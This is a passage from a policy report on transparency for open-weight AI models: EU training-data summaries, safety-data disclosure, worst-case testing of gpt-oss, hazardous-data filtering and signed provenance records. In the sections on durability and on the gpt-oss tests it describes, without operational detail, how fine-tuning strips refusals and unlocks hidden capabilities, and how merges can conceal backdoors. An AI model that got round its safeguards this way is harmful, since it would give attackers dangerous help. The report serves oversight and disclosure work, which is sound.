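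### Whether published summaries inform anyone

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the most thorough study of the EU summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. With support from Mozilla, they turned the template into 242 questions and used them to grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). One evaluator scored each document and another checked the scores.

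In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that by January 2026 they had found only four training data summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In the Phi-4 document, the answer to one question about data reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". They argue that if small open-source groups can produce a good summary, rich companies can too. That seems fair as far as effort goes, but small groups that already publish their data also have less to hide.

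More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers, at Trinity College Dublin, often had trouble finding the summaries. Most developers named Common Crawl without specifying which version they used, so readers could not look up which pages were in it. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this.

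The lab's running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It includes these open-weight models:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
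| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Fully open models rank highest in this table, but even a developer that publishes its data can write an incomplete summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes that the Swiss team declared using crawlers but didn't explain how it used them. The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. These include several Granite models from IBM, despite the company's record score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

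The grades warrant some caution. The researchers chose how much weight to give each question, and they counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclose more than the law requires. A developer could therefore comply with the law and still get a mediocre grade. Bria, which trains image models only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. The researchers did not check the documents against the training data or test whether, for example, a photographer could use a summary to enforce an opt-out.

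The European Commission tells rights holders to expect "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". The template asks for much less about private ones, and for many purposes no description would be enough anyway. Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum access that different questions require:

| What someone wants to know | Minimum access needed |
|---|---|
| Did the developer use personal data? | A description |
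| Did it license its data? | A description |
| Is my name or my book in the data? | A search that answers yes or no |
| Were these test questions in the data? | A search that answers yes or no |
| Does the data represent the people the model will serve? | A large random sample, or all the data |

Neither the EU nor California requires more than a description of the training data. By offering a search service, a developer could answer two of the most common questions without releasing the corpus, avoiding most of the problems with licences and links. The public would have to trust the developer's answers, though, because checking them requires access to the data.

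Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why the developer included it, and that those reasons determine whose writing gets used and whose interests count. For example, research on web crawlers shows that the order in which they visit pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that developers usually write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that the developers could have chosen differently.

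Orr is right that both laws emphasise the composition of training data, although AB 2013 also requires developers to say what purpose the datasets serve. A fuller list of datasets would still help a novelist who wants to know whether a book was included. The reasons for choosing the data matter more to someone who wants to challenge how a model treats Finnish or Swahili, but they are easier to invent after the fact than the list itself. Publishing plans before experiments, as Marin does, is a good defence against that, but few companies would accept it.

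### Whether fine-tuning and safety data escape the objections

Fine-tuning data is tiny by comparison. If Larkfield's 50,000 safety-training examples average 500 tokens each, they total 25 million tokens, which would fit on a memory stick. One person could read a random sample of 1,000 examples in about 25 hours. The objections about size and inspection therefore mostly don't apply to fine-tuning data, although outsiders couldn't be sure that Larkfield had published every example it used.

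Copyright is usually less of a problem too, because developers pay people to write the examples or generate them with another model. But the other model's terms of use may restrict what developers can do with its output. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A developer that has done so would be publishing evidence of the breach if it disclosed its data. It is unclear whether such terms are enforceable, but they give developers a reason not to disclose where the examples came from.

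Conversations with real users may contain private information, unlike invented requests for bomb-making instructions. Those users face a higher risk than people whose text was used in pretraining, because tests for whether a particular text was in the training data work better on fine-tuned models. Developers should withhold such conversations or replace them with synthetic ones.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. Shen and colleagues observe that companies pretrain on as much of the internet as they can and differ mainly in the data they use for goals such as safety. If so, Open Future's argument that everyone uses the same corpus does not apply to fine-tuning. A company could reasonably publish the examples that train its model to refuse requests and keep private the ones that make it good at programming.

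Attackers could study published safety examples to find languages or subjects that the developer neglected. Those who have the weights gain little from this, because they can probe the model directly. The exception is examples that contain harmful answers, which a developer can leave out.

The Olmo and Apertus teams have published their fine-tuning data, and so has Locai, although its base model's pretraining data is not fully public. A developer can release its fine-tuning data even if it can't release the pretraining corpus.

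The EU summary has to cover this data, but the developer can easily leave the dataset unnamed. Suppose the developer of Alder-8B trained the model on 10 trillion tokens of public text and a public safety dataset the size of Larkfield's, about 25 million tokens. The developer would have to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens, so the safety data would get at most a few words in a general description. If the developer later releases a chat version with its own summary, that summary needs to cover only the additional training data. With 500 million tokens of public fine-tuning data in total, the threshold would fall to 15 million tokens, and the developer would have to name the safety dataset.

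## Disclosing safety training and other safety measures

If Larkfield published all 50,000 of its safety-training examples, its customers could read what it taught the model to refuse. They still wouldn't know what other safety measures Larkfield had taken, how well the measures had worked, or how much of their effect would survive in an altered copy of the model. A fuller disclosure could explain how the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data, how it carried out the safety training, which external safeguards it runs, and what its tests found.

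### Which measures travel with the weights

A downloaded model retains the effects of the developer's training but doesn't include separate systems the developer runs, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model.

| Safety measure | Is it in the downloaded weights? | What ends its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Yes, as knowledge the model lacks | Someone supplies the missing knowledge |
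| Safety training | Yes, as a tendency to refuse | Further training |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | No | Whoever runs the model leaves them out |
| Account checks and monitoring | No | Someone runs the model on their own machine |
| Staged release | No | The developer publishes the weights |

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe external filters as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, can guard its own hosted service, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, those protections no longer apply once someone runs the weights on other hardware.

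Some developers also publish their filters. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such tools prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give downstream developers something to build on. Knowing which filter the developer recommends is useful to a company that wants to run a customer-service chatbot, but it doesn't help someone worried about what a stranger will do with the same weights.

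Staged release gives a developer a chance to change its mind, but only until it publishes the weights. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai wrote jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so the company is partly describing its own conduct.

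External safeguards also affect test results. If Larkfield measured its 98% refusal rate with a filter running, the figure applies to its own service and not to the file that customers download.

### Why an accurate account doesn't establish durability

Further training can remove an open-weight model's safety training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards on such models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards.

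Larkfield's account of its safety training could therefore be true in every detail and still describe only the model as released. Much better records have the same limit. The Apertus team's checkpoints show how readily the model refused after each stage of training, but someone else may train it further, and those records don't predict the effect of that training.

Developers can also weaken safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals. A developer who fine-tunes Larkfield's model on insurance documents, for example, and copies the 98% figure into its own release note may unknowingly publish a false statement. It would have to repeat the test on its own version to know whether the figure still holds.

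Researchers have tried to build safety training that resists removal, but the results so far let developers promise little. The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies in 2025 and found that seven had released the weights of at least one model, none of them with tamper-resistant safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The best of these defences held for several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

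There is good reason to distrust a durability claim that only the defence's inventor has tested. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make them harder to remove. A developer making an honest claim would therefore state how much tampering the defence withstood and who tested it.

### Results with and without safeguards

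A refusal rate shows how often a model declines to help, but not how much help it could give if it stopped declining. Suppose two models each give useful answers to 2% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions. Without safety training, one would usefully answer 5% and the other 70%. Their published figures would be identical, although the first is safe mainly because it knows little chemistry and the second depends entirely on its refusals.

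*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). It illustrates the argument with four closed models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

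| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

These models are old and the test was only a demonstration, but the table shows why one column isn't enough. The last three models look similar when compared only on compliance. Bowen and colleagues judge that o1 appears safe behind a controlled interface, as long as OpenAI keeps the weights secure. If OpenAI had published the weights, o1's low compliance rate would have offered little reassurance, and the knowledge column would have been the relevant one.

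The second figure matters more for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. In tests on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap was wider in larger models. A developer therefore shouldn't publish a result from the smallest model in a family as if it applied to the largest.

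FAR.AI compared companies' reports in July 2025 and found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards, and Google only results with them. The open-weight developers disclosed less. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Alibaba gave basic results with safeguards for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Open-weight developers should disclose more than the others, because they have the most reason to expect that someone will remove the safeguards.

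Publishing checkpoints from each stage of training, as the Apertus and Olmo teams do, lets outsiders make part of the comparison themselves. It also gives everyone a version with less safety training. That is probably harmless for models of their size and ability, but the developer of a much more capable model might reasonably share such checkpoints only with testers.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

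A developer can go further by modifying its own model before release, as a determined attacker might, and reporting what the altered version can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable attackers could make the model and whether its release would give them something they didn't already have.

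The study covered biology and cybersecurity. The team left out AI systems' ability to improve themselves, which OpenAI's safety policy also tracks, because it thought the model was far from a dangerous level. The team assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. It then made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and others that it also trained to be as capable as possible in each field.

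It compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

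The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 once, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

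One result clearly shows why it is useful to report scores for both the released model and the modified version. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above human experts. A reader who saw only the first score would not have known that the weights contained this capability.

The study has limits, most of which the team states:

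- It ran the tests on a near-final version of the model, so the figures don't apply exactly to the file that people downloaded.
- It didn't modify the competing open-weight models in the same way. This understates what they could do and makes gpt-oss look slightly more dangerous by comparison.
- It could find only what its own methods brought out. Tse and colleagues say that such tests give a tighter upper bound on the worst case, but a team with better methods could still get further, so the result is strictly a minimum.

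Comparisons with other models also go out of date quickly. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the models used for comparison in August 2025 are far behind. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, because anyone looking for a more capable open-weight model can now find one. But if developers may release any future model that is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, a long series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

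### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the tests before it ran them on gpt-oss. One group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which later published an account of its part (METR, 2025). OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model it had modified in the same way. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers at a meeting.

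OpenAI accepted recommendations only on how to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities and which further tests to run, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not run the tests itself or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Recheck the results of ProtocolQA, a test on faulty laboratory procedures | Fixed errors that had inflated the scores and reran all the models |
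| Train the model on data closer to that test | Added such data |
| Show whether more computing at the time of answering raises scores | Published this for one evaluation |
| State what resources the assumed attacker has | Described them in the study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version that had only lost its refusals |
| Publish clear criteria for rating a model "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

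The first of these changes alone justified the review, because the draft had relied on inflated scores. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts, and so seemed likely to determine whether a model counted as "High".

OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted and the rest as not adopted. METR counts eight, and the recommendation on criteria, which OpenAI partly adopted, may explain the difference. OpenAI carried out only two of the six suggestions for additional tests. Publishing the rejected advice is still useful, because readers can see which checks are missing without having to work them out themselves.

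The unresolved recommendation matters most to anyone relying on the study. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning for them. Outsiders have the weights, so they can check individual scores, but they can't check OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below the thresholds.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though it removed a passage comparing the published study with the earlier draft because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. It discloses all this at the start and in a footnote, which makes the account easier to trust. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a well-meaning biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

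### How common such tests are

Few open-weight developers evaluate their models with the risks of open release in mind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND review published in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four evaluation approaches suited to those risks. They examined how developers had evaluated 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none.

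Paskov and colleagues trace the problem to evaluation practices that developers designed largely for closed models. It makes sense to test a finished closed model with its safeguards running, because users can't reach any other version. A developer that tests an open-weight model the same way covers only one of the many versions people will run.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats tests after malicious fine-tuning as necessary for a worst-case assessment but describes them as uncommon. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so even a willing developer has no settled method to follow.

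The RAND figure measures how developers evaluate models, not how dangerous the models are. A small translation model could fail all four standards and still be harmless. Demanding million-dollar tests from Larkfield would also be excessive, since its model has 8 billion weights and much more capable rivals. Tse and colleagues suggest scaling the effort to how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get intensive testing and outside audits, while one that falls well short would get simplified evaluations.

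### Filtering hazardous data before training

Safety training teaches a model not to use some of what it has learned, while data filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model. Before pretraining, a program screens the documents and removes those on a hazardous subject. Someone who later wants the missing capability has to teach it to the model, which takes far more work than getting a safety-trained model to use what it has already learned.

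O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report the leading experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (2026), a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then tried to restore the lost capability by fine-tuning. Casper estimates that the filtered models were roughly ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute required for training, and Tse and colleagues report that studies of filtering have found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

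OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut back the biology data. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. The team concluded that filtering had not produced easy gains.

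This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving some datasets, and a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove all the relevant material. Casper and colleagues take the two results to mean that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how the developer does it. They conclude from the wider research that the effects of filtering last when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field, but that it does much less to change a simple tendency, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, or to remove a narrow scientific topic.

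Filtering has other limits:

- **Information from outside.** A model that never learned a subject can still use a document that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge, not the ability to read.
- **Useful material.** Their filter also removed many harmless documents. A company selling a model to biologists might not accept that loss.
- **Mixed uses.** Attackers and defenders in computer security need much the same knowledge, so it isn't clear that filtering can separate them.
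- **Scale and language.** Filters have to work on trillions of tokens in many languages, and a developer may discover a failure only after an expensive training run.

Casper calls the Deep Ignorance result a proof of concept, but it is still the best evidence that any safety measure can survive determined fine-tuning. It also gives buyers a reason to ask about pretraining as well as safety training. But Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used. Without those figures, researchers can't easily work out why one filter succeeded and another failed.

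A statement that the developer "filtered harmful content" could describe either experiment. A useful disclosure would give the subjects the filter covers, the languages it can handle, the share of documents it removed and how much useful material was lost. The strongest evidence would be a comparison with a second model trained without the filter. Training two large models would be too expensive for most developers, but they could run the comparison at a small scale and say so.

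### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Describing a safety measure may help people defeat it. This concern is strongest for external safeguards on a hosted service, where an attacker can't see the filter and may get only a few attempts before losing the account. Knowing which phrases the filter blocks would save the attacker a lot of trouble. Secrecy about safety training protects an open-weight model much less, since attackers can probe the model directly.

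A careless report could still do harm. Detailed instructions for the modifications would help people who couldn't have worked them out alone. A complete list of the documents that a biology filter removed would show someone planning an attack what to read. Even publishing only a score carries some risk, because if one model greatly outperforms others on dangerous tasks, attackers can learn which one to download.

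OpenAI addressed the objection in its own study by describing its modifications only in general terms and not releasing the modified weights. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk. The Apertus team similarly withheld the detailed criteria of its manual review but published its benchmark scores. In both cases, readers learned the results but got little help in repeating the dangerous part of the work.

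Under the minimum that Bowen and colleagues propose, every company would say whether its model exceeds dangerous-capability thresholds set in advance, and would consider publishing the scores. Government institutes would get access, under strict security, to versions without safeguards so that they could test the claims themselves. The EU already lets its AI Office request a detailed account of safety training, but only for systemic-risk models.

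The authorities would have to receive such a report before an open-weight model is released, while the developer can still act on their findings.

Confidential reporting protects the details, but the public has to trust that the officials looked closely and would say so if they found something wrong. A minimum report would also be much less informative if the thresholds stayed secret, as they did for gpt-oss. Developers could publish the thresholds without telling an attacker how to modify a model, and readers would then know what "below the threshold" means.

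## Records of a model's origin and fine-tuning history

Test results and training summaries describe a model as its developer released it. Someone who downloads a derivative also needs to know which model it started from and what each later developer changed. A provenance record stores that history in a few fields, most of which software could fill in.

### What goes into a record

| Field | What it contains | What it is for |
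|---|---|---|
| File hash | A short string computed from each file in the release | Recognising the exact model |
| Signature | A code computed from the hashes with the releasing party's secret key | Showing who vouched for the files |
| Releasing party | A company, project or person, with a contact address | Reporting faults |
| Base model and version | The name and hash of every model whose weights went into this one | Tracing inherited faults and licence terms |
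| Modifications | For each step, in order, the method, the data and any other model that generated the data | Seeing how the model differs from its base |
| Safety measures | What each step added, removed or weakened, and whether anyone retested the result | Deciding which earlier test results still apply |
| Date | When the releasing party published the files | Telling versions apart |

A record should include the base model's name and a hash of its files, because a developer can replace the files on a download page without renaming the model. The hash identifies one exact version. The record should also list the training steps in order, since later fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training.

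### How hashing and signing work

Larkfield's model has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, splits a file that large into about 250 million blocks of 64 bytes. It starts with a fixed string of 256 bits and mixes each block into it in turn. The final string is the hash, which programs usually display as 64 letters and digits.

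Each block affects everything that follows, so changing a single bit anywhere in the file changes about half the bits of the result.

A release contains more than weights. It also has settings files, a file that defines the tokens, and sometimes code. These can matter as much as the weights: a faulty settings file was what made a pre-release Apertus model invent the results of its tools. A signature should therefore cover the whole set of files:

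1. Larkfield generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. It hashes every file and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. A program combines the manifest with the private key to produce the signature, which is another short string.
4. Larkfield publishes the files, the manifest and the signature.
5. A customer hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
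6. The customer's software checks the signature against the manifest and the public key. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact manifest.

This works as long as the signature scheme is sound. If an old scheme weakens, Larkfield can re-sign the same files with a newer one.

The customer still has to know that the public key is Larkfield's, since an impostor can publish a key too. Sigstore, a free signing service, addresses this by tying each signature to an account, such as a company email address, and recording it in a public log. Larkfield can watch the log for signatures someone else has made in its name. A thief who gets into Larkfield's account can still sign a tampered model, though the signature would appear in the log.

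Larkfield can also sign the wrong file by mistake. Rio de Janeiro's city government says it uploaded the wrong version of Rio 3.5 Open. If the city had signed that upload, the signature would still have been valid.

Hashing and signing establish a model's identity but give no information about its behaviour, because neither involves running the model. If Larkfield changed one weight very slightly, the new hash would look unrelated to the old one, though no user could tell the two models apart. If an employee planted a backdoor before release, the hash would not reveal it.

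### The formats in use

Most documentation for open-weight models is in model cards. The author decides what to include, so one card may explain every training step while another has a single line. A card on Hugging Face can start with a short block of labels that software can read, such as licence, language and base model.

The base-model label links a derivative to its parent and can show whether the derivative is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge. Hugging Face uses these labels to display family trees. The uploader supplies the label and can leave it out. The label also doesn't specify which version of the parent's files the uploader used.

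The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published the first stable version of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool builds a manifest of all the files in a release and signs it, either through Sigstore or with a company's own keys.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have sections for AI models, where a developer can list datasets, licences, training details and parent models. These formats come closest to a full provenance record, but developers can leave most of the relevant fields empty.

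Casper and colleagues found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's provenance, such as watermarks hidden in its weights, in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Some developers may have used such techniques without reporting them.

### A sample record and three ways to break it

Suppose Corley, an invented insurance company, fine-tunes Larkfield's model to answer questions about claims and publishes the result. The records for all three models in the chain could look like this, with hashes shortened.

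| Field | Alder-8B | Larkfield-Chat | Corley-Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | 3f9a… | b71c… | 08de… |
| Released and signed by | Alder's developer | Larkfield | Corley |
| Base model | None | Alder-8B (3f9a…) | Larkfield-Chat (b71c…) |
| Method | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Data | 15 trillion tokens, described in a public summary | 150,000 conversations and 50,000 safety examples, about 100 million tokens in all | 20,000 insurance documents, about 40 million tokens |
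| Safety measures | No safety training | Safety training added; refuses 98% of test prompts | No further safety training; refuses 93% of the same prompts |
| Date | 2 February 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 7 September 2026 |

A customer of Corley can trace the hashes back from Corley-Claims to Alder-8B. Each company signs its record along with its files, so nobody else can alter an entry without invalidating the signature.

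The links between the models are still only claims. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so nobody can compute Larkfield's hash from Corley's file. Corley copied that hash into the base-model field. It identifies exactly which model Corley claims to have used, but it isn't evidence that Corley used it.

Now suppose that Corley leaves a training step out of the record. Its claims assessors complained that the model wouldn't discuss poisonings, so after the refusal test an engineer trained it on 3,000 more examples that answered such questions. Nobody updated the record. Corley then hashed and signed the final files, so a customer who checks them finds nothing wrong, even though the 93% figure describes a version that Corley never released.

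Corley could also have merged Larkfield-Chat with Birch-Legal, another company's derivative of Alder-8B, by averaging their weights, and named only Larkfield-Chat in the record. If the maker of Birch-Legal later warned its users about a backdoor, Corley's customers would have no reason to think the warning concerned them. An accurate record would list both parents and their shares in the average. If the record format has room for only one base model, even an honest modifier would have to leave out a parent.

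The last case is a model trained on another model's outputs. Suppose Corley had a large commercial model write the 20,000 documents but described them only as "insurance documents". The base-model field would be correct, because Corley copied no weights from the commercial model. Yet Corley-Claims could pick up that model's mistakes, refusal habits and even its name, as Apertus 1.5 apparently did from text that other models had written. The record should therefore list the commercial model as a data source. Customers could then check whether its terms of use allow this kind of training.

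The hashes and signatures would be valid in all three cases. A statistical test of the weights might expose the hidden second parent. An accurate account of the missing step or the source of the documents would probably have to come from Corley.

### What the records on Hugging Face look like

Real records are much less detailed than the sample. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined had a model card. The median card was about 238 words long. A few very long cards, including one of 2.8 million words, raise the average to 436.

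Models that belong to a family almost always have a model card, but the parent's card is on average roughly twice as long as the derivative's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. Around 30% of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg interpret this as people putting less effort into documentation. That seems right for explanations of a model's purpose and limits, which need a human author. But automation could improve provenance records. Training software already has the base model's files, the settings and the dataset's name, so it can record them more reliably than someone filling in a form afterwards. A short card also does less harm if it identifies the parent model precisely, because readers can then look up the rest.

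Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models derived through two or more rounds of modification. Corley-Claims would be one of these. Users of such a model depend on at least two modifiers to have described their work accurately.

The family trees cannot show how often people hide a model's origin. They rely on labels that uploaders provide, so a derivative with no label looks like an unrelated model.

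### Undisclosed and disputed base models

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

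Cursor had done a great deal of its own training. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is not quite the same. Customers had been paying for a derivative of Kimi without knowing it, when one line in the announcement would have told them. They found out only because traces of the name remained, which a more careful company could have removed.

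In July 2025, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper reporting an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The next day, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025).

Zhang (2025) reports that the anonymous accuser calculated a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights and pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some code, but that is different from reusing weights, and an open-source licence may allow it. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated models would look on the same measure.

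A signed provenance record would have helped much more in Cursor's case than in Huawei's. Cursor left out the base model but made no false statement about it, so a mandatory field would have forced it to name Kimi or lie. Huawei had already publicly denied using another company's model as a base, so a signed record that listed no base model would only have repeated the denial.

### The EU's one-third rule

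EU law requires almost no one who modifies a model to keep any record. The European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Commission's guidelines use the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. For Alder-8B and Larkfield's fine-tuning, it gives:

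| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training Alder-8B on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | (7.2 × 10²³) ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Larkfield is 50,000 times below the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in fine-tuning as in the original training, so only the token count matters, and Larkfield would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Very few modifications are that large. For version 1.5, the Apertus team trained its small model on about 4 trillion tokens beyond the original 15 trillion. An outsider who did the same would probably have stayed under the threshold.

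Cursor may be an exception. If a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor added three times as much computing as the original model used, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then count as a provider if it offers the model in the EU.

Modifiers don't always know how much computing went into the original. The Model Documentation Form sends that figure to the authorities and not to downstream developers. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the amount uses a fallback threshold:

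- a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it is any other general-purpose model

For Alder-8B, the fallback is about a seventh of the true threshold, and Larkfield would still be almost 7,000 times below the fallback. The fallback will usually be stricter, so a company planning a very large modification has good reason to ask for the real figure.

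Above the threshold, the new provider documents only its modification. Its technical file covers the changes, and its copyright policy and public summary cover the data it added. The summary must also name the base model. If the provider releases the result free of charge under an open-source licence, it can also use the exemption from the technical file, unless the base is a systemic-risk model.

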